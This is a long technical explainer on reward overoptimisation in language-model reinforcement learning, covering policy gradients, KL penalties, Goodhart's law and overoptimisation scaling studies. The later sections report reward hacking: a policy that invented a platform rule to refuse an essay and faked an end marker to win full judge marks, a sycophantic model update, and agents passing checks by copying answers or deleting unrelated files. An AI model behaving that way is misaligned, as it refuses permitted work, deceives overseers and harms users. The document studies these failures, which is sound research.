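# Reward overoptimisation under sparse rewards: how training on a final score changes intermediate tokens

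## Training a language model on a single score at the end

Reward overoptimisation happens when training keeps raising a model's score after the quality the score is meant to measure has stopped improving. It matters for large language models because much of their later training relies on scores. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces a response, a procedure scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The response usually gets a single score once it is complete, but the algorithm adjusts the probability of every token in it, including reasoning that the scoring procedure may never have examined.

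### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (often more than 50,000), draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. It stops when it draws a special end marker or reaches a length limit. The added tokens are the response.

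A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70. Asked how many are left, a model that writes out its working might respond, "12 × 8 = 96. 96 − 70 = 26. Answer: 26."

Reinforcement learning usually models such processes as Markov decision processes, in which an agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and may receive a reward. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, apply this framework to text generation. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far. The action is the next token. The new state is the old one with that token appended, so the transition is deterministic and only the choice of token is random. The model is the policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability in each state. After "12 × 8 =", for instance, a weak model might give "96" a probability of 0.8 and "86" a probability of 0.2.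 The chosen token becomes part of the state, and the model conditions every later token on it.

The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $y_t$ is the token at step $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $T$ is the length of the response.

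When a language model is trained on a single score at the end, the reward is zero at every step until the model writes the end marker, when it receives the whole score. Researchers call this a sparse or terminal reward. A dense reward would come at many steps, for example after each line of working. Intermediate tokens are those the model writes before the reward arrives. They include reasoning steps and, for a model that issues commands, its earlier commands.

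Some researchers, such as Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the prompt as the only state and the whole response as one action, which is called a bandit problem. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) shows that this description is equivalent to the token-by-token one as long as later rewards count for as much as earlier ones, which is the usual setting for language models. The token-by-token description also shows where in the response probabilities changed, while the single-action description shows only whether the whole response became more or less likely.

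### Why the score waits for the last token

The quality of a token often depends on later tokens. The word "First" at the start of the baker problem is neither good nor bad. Even "12 × 8 = 86" does little harm if the next line reads "No, 96". *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) explicitly states the usual assumption that only the quality of the complete sequence matters, so the reward function evaluates the finished text.

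Helpfulness, truthfulness and safety also tend to be properties of a whole response. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) contrast reinforcement learning on this point with supervised training, which teaches a model to predict the next token of an example text. They argue that supervised training can teach these qualities if the examples contain enough of them, but it optimises them only indirectly, and people may still judge the results unhelpful or untruthful.

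Training on a single final score also has a practical advantage. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) derive the policy gradient, the rule by which training turns a final score into changes at every token, and point out that the scoring function need not be differentiable. Trainers can therefore use anything that returns a number, such as a neural network, a string comparison or a suite of software tests. But learning is harder, because the training method has only one number from which to determine which of hundreds or thousands of tokens contributed to the score, a problem called credit assignment. Xiao and Zhu grant that immediate and frequent feedback would make training easier, and some methods do score individual tokens or steps.

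### The objective and the KL penalty

Trainers who use a learned score rarely maximise it alone. They keep a reference model, the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and subtract a charge for moving away from it. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

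The first term is the average score $R$ over prompts $x$ from a training set $\mathcal{D}$ and responses $y$ generated by the policy. The second is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its weight relative to the score. As Lambert explains, a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point, which leaves it less freedom to pursue reward. The penalty is included because the score is imperfect. Brown and colleagues say its purpose is to keep responses plausible under the reference model, so that training does not drift into degenerate text that the score happens to favour.

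KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. In a single state $s$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

where the sum runs over every token $a$ in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose that after "12 × 8 =" the reference model gives "96" and "86" the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and that training has moved the policy to 0.95 and 0.05. The divergence in that state is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.8) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.2), or about 0.09 nats.

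Logarithms turn products into sums. The divergence over whole responses therefore equals the sum of the divergences in the states along the way, averaged over the responses that the policy writes. This lets trainers charge the penalty token by token. A common form uses the log ratio for the token that the policy actually wrote, which comes to the same thing on average:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \quad \text{for every } t, \text{ with } R(x,y) \text{ added at } t = T.$$

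*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) reports that open-source implementations of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training algorithm) assign the score for the whole response to its last token.

The penalty is dense and measures how far the policy departs from the reference model at each token. A departure that corrects a mistake gets the same penalty as an equally large one that introduces a mistake. The only information about quality comes from the sparse score, $R$, at the end. *KTAE* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, reports that recent work in that area typically sets $\beta$ to 0, which removes the penalty.

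### Reward models, answer verifiers and end-state checks

Suppose the model answers the baker problem with "12 × 8 = 86. 86 − 70 = 26. Answer: 26." Both lines of working are wrong, since 12 × 8 is 96 and 86 − 70 is 16, but the errors cancel and the final answer is correct. The score depends on how much of the response the scoring procedure checks.

A reward model takes in all of it. This is a neural network that scores complete responses, and trainers build it from human preferences. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and training fits the network so that the difference between its two scores predicts their choice. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers $y_a$ to $y_b$ is

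$$\Pr(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big),$$

where $r$ is the network's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the design that Xiao and Zhu describe, the network processes the prompt and the response together, and a last layer converts its representation of the final position into one number. The network learns from comparisons, but during reinforcement learning it scores each response on its own.

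The reward model may fail to mark down the faulty working, because it has learned whatever features went along with raters' approval. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list an authoritative tone and formatting among the features that training can exploit. A confident, neatly laid-out version of the faulty working could therefore score higher than terse but correct working.

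An answer verifier is a program that picks out a response's final answer and compares it with the known one, ignoring everything else, including tone. Trainers use it in mathematics and other fields where a program can test correctness. If the known answer is 26, the verifier gives full marks to correct working that ends in 26, to a bare "Answer: 26", and to a page of irrelevant text that ends in 26. Wang and colleagues describe such responses as an equivalence class, in which a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. Errors seldom cancel out, so over many problems sound working will usually score higher than unsound working. The verifier therefore does encourage sound working, but only insofar as it leads to right answers.

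End-state checks are used to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. *ECHO* (2026) describes agents that work in a command-line terminal, where they edit files, run tests, read the errors and issue further commands until a verifier marks the attempt as a success or failure. The terminal returns output after every command, but the reward is sparse, delayed and binary. In the terminal training set-up of *ANTE* (2026), a hidden test determines the outcome after the episode ends, and one episode may run to 120 steps and about 48,000 generated tokens.

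For the baker problem, the task might be to write the number of remaining rolls to a file, and the check would open the file and look for 26. It ignores the agent's own claims of success, which is a real strength. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) uses such checks to select recorded examples, not as a reward, and credits them with removing cases in which an agent claims success without having solved the problem. But the check doesn't examine how the agent got the number. One agent may calculate 26 properly, another may reach it through two cancelling errors, and another may find the expected number elsewhere on the machine and copy it, and all three would pass. An agent that deleted somebody's unrelated folder on the way would pass too, unless the check covered that folder.

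Careful test-writing narrows this gap but doesn't close it. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark for terminal agents, requires every test to pass after a known good solution is run and to fail when nothing is run. These two trials catch tests that reject correct work and tests that an untouched machine would pass, but neither would catch a test that accepts a copied answer.

### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

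Reward models, answer verifiers and end-state checks supply a proxy reward, the score that training maximises. It stands in for the true reward, which is what the trainers want. Overoptimisation is continuing to train after increases in the proxy reward have stopped increasing the true reward. Reward hacking is getting a high proxy reward through behaviour that does poorly on the true reward.

The method depends on the premise, stated in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), that raising the average proxy reward should also raise the average true reward if the proxy is good. Experiments have measured where this stops being true for reward models.

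Usage of "reward overoptimisation" and "reward hacking" varies. Wang and colleagues list reward overoptimisation among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking, while *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) applies it to a model that exploits flaws in its reward model and produces nonsensical text. The distinction is useful because overoptimisation describes a stretch of training and shows up in averages, whereas a single response can be a reward hack. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives a test for individual solutions, which counts a solution as a reward hack if its proxy reward is at or above one threshold and its true reward is at or below another. In the paper's coding experiments, the proxy is the score from the tests used in training, and a separate "gold" test suite, unavailable during training, stands in for the true reward.

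By that test, whether the response with the cancelling errors is a hack depends on what the trainers want. If they want only the number of rolls, the model got lucky and the full marks are fair. If they want working that a reader can follow and that would hold up with different numbers, the response fails even though the answer verifier gave it full marks. Anyone measuring overoptimisation therefore has to define the true reward first.

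## How a proxy score parts from the goal it stands for

Goodhart's law is that a proxy for a goal tends to become less reliable once people aim for the proxy itself. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces this wording to Hoskin (1996), while *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits Strathern (1997). The 2018 paper illustrates the law with a campaign against rats in French-colonial Hanoi. The authorities paid a bounty for each rat's tail, assuming that a tail meant a dead rat, but rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go so that they could breed.

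*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "Goodharting" to mean that optimising the proxy improves behaviour at first, then makes it worse past some threshold. Anyone training a language model needs to know where that threshold lies, but Goodhart's law doesn't help locate it. Gao and colleagues measured the threshold for reward models, and later studies have reused their design.

### An experiment with a gold model

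Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human judges because having people judge responses throughout training would have cost too much. This "gold" model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and they treated its score as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers set aside 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the other 90,000 to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time. They scored the policy's responses with both models but used only the proxy's score in the optimisation.

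They optimised in two ways. PPO changes the policy's parameters. Best-of-n sampling leaves the parameters alone: the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Picking winners still changes how likely each response is to come out, so best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence from the reference model too:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

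Choosing from 1,000 responses comes to 5.9 nats, and choosing from 60,000 comes to 10.0.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of only 12 million parameters, the response the proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", which got 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. The highest out of 100 was a description of a tornado, which got 0.90 from the proxy but −0.34 from the gold model. The highest out of 30,000 was an account of potholes, which got 0.95 from the proxy and 0.55 from the gold model. Scores for single prompts vary erratically like this, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

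### The rise and fall of the gold score

On average the proxy score kept rising as optimisation went on, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two formulas, one for each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

$R$ is the average gold score, shifted so that the reference model gets 0. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the reference model. We take the square root because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. For example, moving a coin's probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a KL divergence of 0.020 nats, and moving it twice as far, to 0.7, gives about four times as much, 0.082. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score climbs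 at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty, which is usually written with the same letter.) Both coefficients depend on the proxy, including its size and the amount of data behind it.

For best-of-n sampling with the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which reaches zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$. The height there is $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1$.

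| Distance $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Responses sampled, $n$ | Gold score $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Someone who sampled 22,000 responses per prompt would do no better than someone who sampled six, and the proxy score would give no sign of it. (One caption in the paper labels $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but that expression gives the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

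The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at about 1.8, at a distance of about 4.5 (a KL divergence of about 20 nats). The curve's formula can't hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues kept the formula because the alternatives they tried either predicted later data less well or needed an extra coefficient.

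The researchers had chosen both formulas by trial, so the fits alone prove little. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger because they settled on it when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, then ran the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$ and found that the new gold scores followed its prediction. For reinforcement learning, they could only fit the formula to the early part of curves they had already seen and check it against the rest.

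### What moved the peak

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimisation, with $\beta$ shrinking smoothly under both methods as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons did not change the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

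The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. This surprised the researchers, who had thought a larger policy might overoptimise sooner. They tried only two sizes, so the finding is weak evidence about policies hundreds of times larger.

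Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, then added one at several weights. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. All runs followed the same curve of gold score against divergence, and a heavier penalty halted progress along it sooner, much like early stopping. This can still help, because stopping near the peak is better than going past it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

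Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach a similar gold score. Lambert estimates about ten times as much in *Lecture 9* of his course on training from human feedback. Best-of-n sampling searches close to the reference model, whereas each PPO update starts from where the last one ended, so the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

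"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. A change to a policy can increase divergence without affecting either the proxy score or the gold-standard score, and a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The curves show when the gold score falls but not why. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal, and add that these often occur together.

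Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Selecting the responses with the highest proxy scores also selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team on height alone. Tall players may well be better on average, but the tallest candidates will usually be less exceptional at basketball than in height.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy was found to track the goal. Suppose that, among the responses raters compared, the longer one was always better. A reward model trained on those comparisons may learn that longer is always better, and the policy may then write answers far longer than any the raters saw, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. Gao and colleagues report very long answers of this kind in other experiments. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between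 regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that extremal failures are harder to foresee because behaviour can change sharply.

Causal Goodhart can also involve length. Informative answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality, but the information is what makes them good. In this case, length doesn't contribute to quality even among ordinary answers, so a policy that pads its answers makes them longer without adding information.

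Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent whose aims differ from those of whoever set the measure, as the Hanoi rat catchers' did. For a language model, Gao and colleagues take it to mean that the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this and cautioned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

### Why independent noise cannot produce a fall

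The regressional form is simple enough to work out exactly. Let $X$ be the true reward of a response, $Z$ an error independent of $X$, and $\hat X = X + Z$ the proxy reward. Suppose $X$ and $Z$ are normally distributed. We want to find the average true reward among responses with a given proxy reward $\hat x$.

Write $X'$ and $\hat X'$ for the amounts by which $X$ and $\hat X$ exceed their averages, and define

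$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

This is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true reward. Now consider the part of the true reward left over after subtracting $\lambda \hat X'$. Its covariance with the proxy is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X' - \lambda \hat X',\, \hat X') = \mathrm{Var}(X) - \lambda\big(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)\big) = 0.$$

The first term is simply $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ because the error is independent of the true reward. Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so the leftover part averages zero whatever the proxy reward is. Therefore

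$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \lambda\,\big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big).$$

If the error has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, then $\lambda = 0.8$. A response whose proxy reward is 3 points above average has an expected true reward 2.4 points above average, and the other 0.6 is expected error. This shortfall grows as the proxy gets noisier. But $\lambda$ is always positive, so a higher proxy reward means a higher expected true reward. Best-of-n sampling selects responses only by proxy reward, so under these assumptions its average gain in true reward is $\lambda$ times its gain in proxy reward, at every $n$. Further optimisation might add little true reward, but it would never lower the expected true reward.

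Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for real reward models. The error may have a different distribution from the one assumed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that heavy-tailed error can make optimisation harmful. Or the error may depend on the response, as it does when a reward model scores text unlike its training data.

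Gao and colleagues favour the second explanation. They attribute the amount by which $\alpha$ falls below the slope of the proxy score to regressional Goodhart, and most of the $\beta$ term to extremal Goodhart. $\beta$ shrinks as the proxy reward model gets larger, which fits this reading because a larger model should score unfamiliar text more accurately. However, this is an interpretation of fitted coefficients. They did not separate the two causes by experiment or find a formula that predicted the proxy score well.

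If they are right, collecting new comparisons during training should help with one kind of error and not the other. Suppose developers split the same total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and retrain the reward model on fresh responses before each stage. If distances add up and the coefficients stay the same, the formula becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d + \beta_{\text{RL}} \log k).$$

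Retraining adds $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$ to the gold score, which offsets part of the decline, and leaves the $\alpha$ term unchanged. This is only a calculation, since the researchers did not run the staged version, and the formula must break down when the stages become very short.

### Overoptimisation outside the original set-up

A gold model stands in for people, and errors it shares with its proxies don't appear as a gap between their scores. Lambert describes a method from Anthropic that uses human preferences throughout. Researchers split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and scored the policy with both. A gap between the two scores reveals errors specific to one model, but not errors that both models share because of the raters or the type of network.

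He also recounts how, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to endorse nearly anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. The update had done well on offline benchmarks, and test users had preferred it to the previous version. Some expert testers had said it felt off, but no evaluation measured flattery.

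Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods at seven penalty weights each. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. The policies' win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and policies with smaller penalty weights often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

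The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, which is the form of the best-of-n formula. The results therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as $d$ increases, but they don't determine the exact form of the curve.

Unlike Gao and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller policies overoptimised more. The two findings may be compatible, because in direct methods the policy also serves as the reward model. A smaller policy therefore means a smaller reward model, and small reward models performed worse in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

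Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how many different policies can fit the same set of comparisons. For example, suppose there are three possible responses, and one rater prefers the first to the second while another prefers the second to the first. If the reference model gives those two responses equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives each of them 1% and the unrated third response 98%.

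### How much optimisation a set of comparisons can support

The 2022 experiment left one practical relationship unclear: how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons behind the reward model. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed an answer. They treat the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and prove that the average gain $\Delta$ over the reference model satisfies

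$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

$K$ is the limit on KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The two quantities inside the minimum come from separate limits. For the divergence limit, a standard inequality shows that the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. Setting $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ minimises this bound, giving $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other limit holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the rest. The best of $m$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, so the gain grows very slowly with the number of responses compared.

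Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$. With less divergence, the policy leaves information in the comparisons unused, and with more, it risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The gain grows slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, a hundredfold increase from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about a quarter.

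They tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and $\log M$ for 99.0%. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fit marginally better. The square root's advantage with noise-free labels was clearer for the larger proxies. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence against fast growth with $M$ than for the square root specifically.

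In these experiments, the researchers selected or reweighted responses that the reference model had already generated. They did not train a policy, but they list doing so among the next steps. Their formula sets an upper limit on the gain but does not describe the decline beyond the peak, so it supplements rather than replaces the curves of Gao and colleagues.

### Training against newer judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies using current open models and a similar design. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a language model that scored responses from 0 to 9. The study used its scores to train smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

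Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the training judge's top score while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, as they had with larger proxies in 2022. Liu and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty would help, using their largest non-reasoning judge, one 8-billion-parameter policy and weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy hacked the judge at every weight. The test was narrow, but its result agrees with the earlier finding despite a different training algorithm and much newer models.

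Reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed at first to solve the problem, because gold scores rose along with the training scores. Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses would not have predicted this, since the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored higher on a standard agreement measure (87.8) than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (85.9). Judges can apparently agree with the gold judge on typical text and still differ greatly in how they respond to text that training has optimised against them.

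When Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that one policy had refused to write an essay on habits that lead to success. It invented a platform rule against writing essays, inserted a fake marker for the end of its response and added a note praising the refusal. The gold judge gave this full marks, although its instructions included checking for attempts to game the score. The researchers found the same strategy throughout 100 responses they inspected. It also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's entries to a baseline model's about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark.

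This comes close to the adversarial form that Gao and colleagues had expected only in more capable systems. The policy need not have intended anything, because training rewards whatever text raises the score. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. Policies trained against judges that had not learned from it showed ordinary hacking, with falling gold scores. A plausible explanation is that the reasoning judges picked up the gold judge's blind spots along with its standards. The gold score then rose with the proxy score while the responses became useless, so a plot of the two would have shown no overoptimisation.

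## How one final score changes every earlier token

In the baker problem, a response that reaches 26 through two errors that cancel out gets full marks from an answer verifier. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of every token in that response, including the "86" in "12 × 8 = 86". The formula that turns a final reward into changes at each token shows why.

### From a final reward to a gradient

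For a given prompt $x$, training tries to raise the average reward

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and the sum runs over all possible responses. The gradient $\nabla J$ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises $J$ fastest. Changing the parameters changes how likely each response is but not the reward it would get, so

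$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$. It replaces a sum over far too many responses with an average, which trainers can estimate from a few responses the policy has written. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

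$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

The new term $b$ is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward. Subtracting it reduces noise and leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities in any state $s$ add up to 1:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

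This gradient estimator is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The factor $R - b$ has no index $t$, so the same number multiplies the log-probability gradient of every token in the response. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu point out in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) that when a response succeeds because of one correct step in the middle, its preamble and filler get the same credit as that step.

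Equal multipliers don't change all tokens equally, though. A language model gives each possible next token a number called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. When the policy writes token $a$ in state $s$, the slope of the token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - \pi(a \mid s)$. With a multiplier of 0.5, a token with probability 0.999 gets a push of 0.0005 on its logit, while one with probability 0.2 gets 0.4. The update therefore mostly affects tokens the model was unsure about.

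Averaging over many responses also separates useful tokens from filler. The average gradient on the logit $z(s,a)$ of token $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z(s,a)} = d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big).$$

Here $d(s)$ is the probability that the policy reaches state $s$, $V(s)$ is the average final reward from there, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average final reward once the policy has written token $a$ in that state. The token's advantage is $Q - V$. Filler that doesn't affect the outcome has an advantage of zero, and the updates it receives from successful and failed responses cancel out. Mishra and colleagues call uniform credit a "credit assignment failure", which is a fair description of what happens in a single response. Uniform credit makes the gradient noisy, but the gradient is correct when averaged over enough responses.

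### What PPO and GRPO change

PPO replaces the single baseline with one for each token. As Lambert explains, a second copy of the model learns to predict, at each point in the text, the reward still to come. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the ideal prediction $V(s_t)$ is the chance of success given the text so far. In the simplest setting, the multiplier for token $t$ is $R - V(s_t)$.

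Suppose a policy has a 0.3 chance of solving the baker problem until it writes the correct product, and a 0.9 chance afterwards. If it succeeds and the value estimates are exact, every token up to and including the product gets +0.7, and every later token gets +0.1. Within this one response, the preamble gets as much credit as the product, even though only the product raised the chance of success.

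Lowering $\lambda$, a PPO setting, can make credit more local. At $\lambda = 1$ the multiplier is $R - V(s_t)$, and at lower values it depends more on how the value estimate changes over the next few tokens. The drawback, described in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), is that the final reward reaches token $t$ scaled by $\lambda^{T-t}$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 100 places before the end receives 0.6% of it. Accurate value estimates could supply the missing information to earlier tokens, but *SPPO* (2026) reports that in long reasoning tasks the estimate often converges on the outcome well before the end, so credit depends more on a token's position than on its contribution.

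GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has no value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in response $i$ gets the same multiplier, $A_i$. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the multiplier for a correct response is the square root of the ratio of wrong to right responses. If one response in 16 is correct, each of its tokens gets +3.9 and each token in the other 15 gets −0.26. A lucky guess on a hard problem is therefore reinforced very strongly. If all 16 responses are right or all are wrong, every multiplier is zero.

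Uniform credit matters more for agents, whose responses contain many separate decisions. *DRACO* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, notes that GRPO gives every decision in an attempt identical credit. If an agent deletes an unrelated folder and then passes the end-state check, the deletion gets the same multiplier as the command that completed the task. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also observes that updates from a shared advantage don't always point towards higher reward at individual tokens.

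PPO and GRPO also clip their updates to limit the size of each step. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction (often 20%) from its value when the policy generated the response, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction. But neither algorithm adds information about quality. Even a perfect value estimate would only give the chance of a good final score, so it would credit a token for raising the proxy reward, whether or not the token helped the true reward.

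### A two-token example

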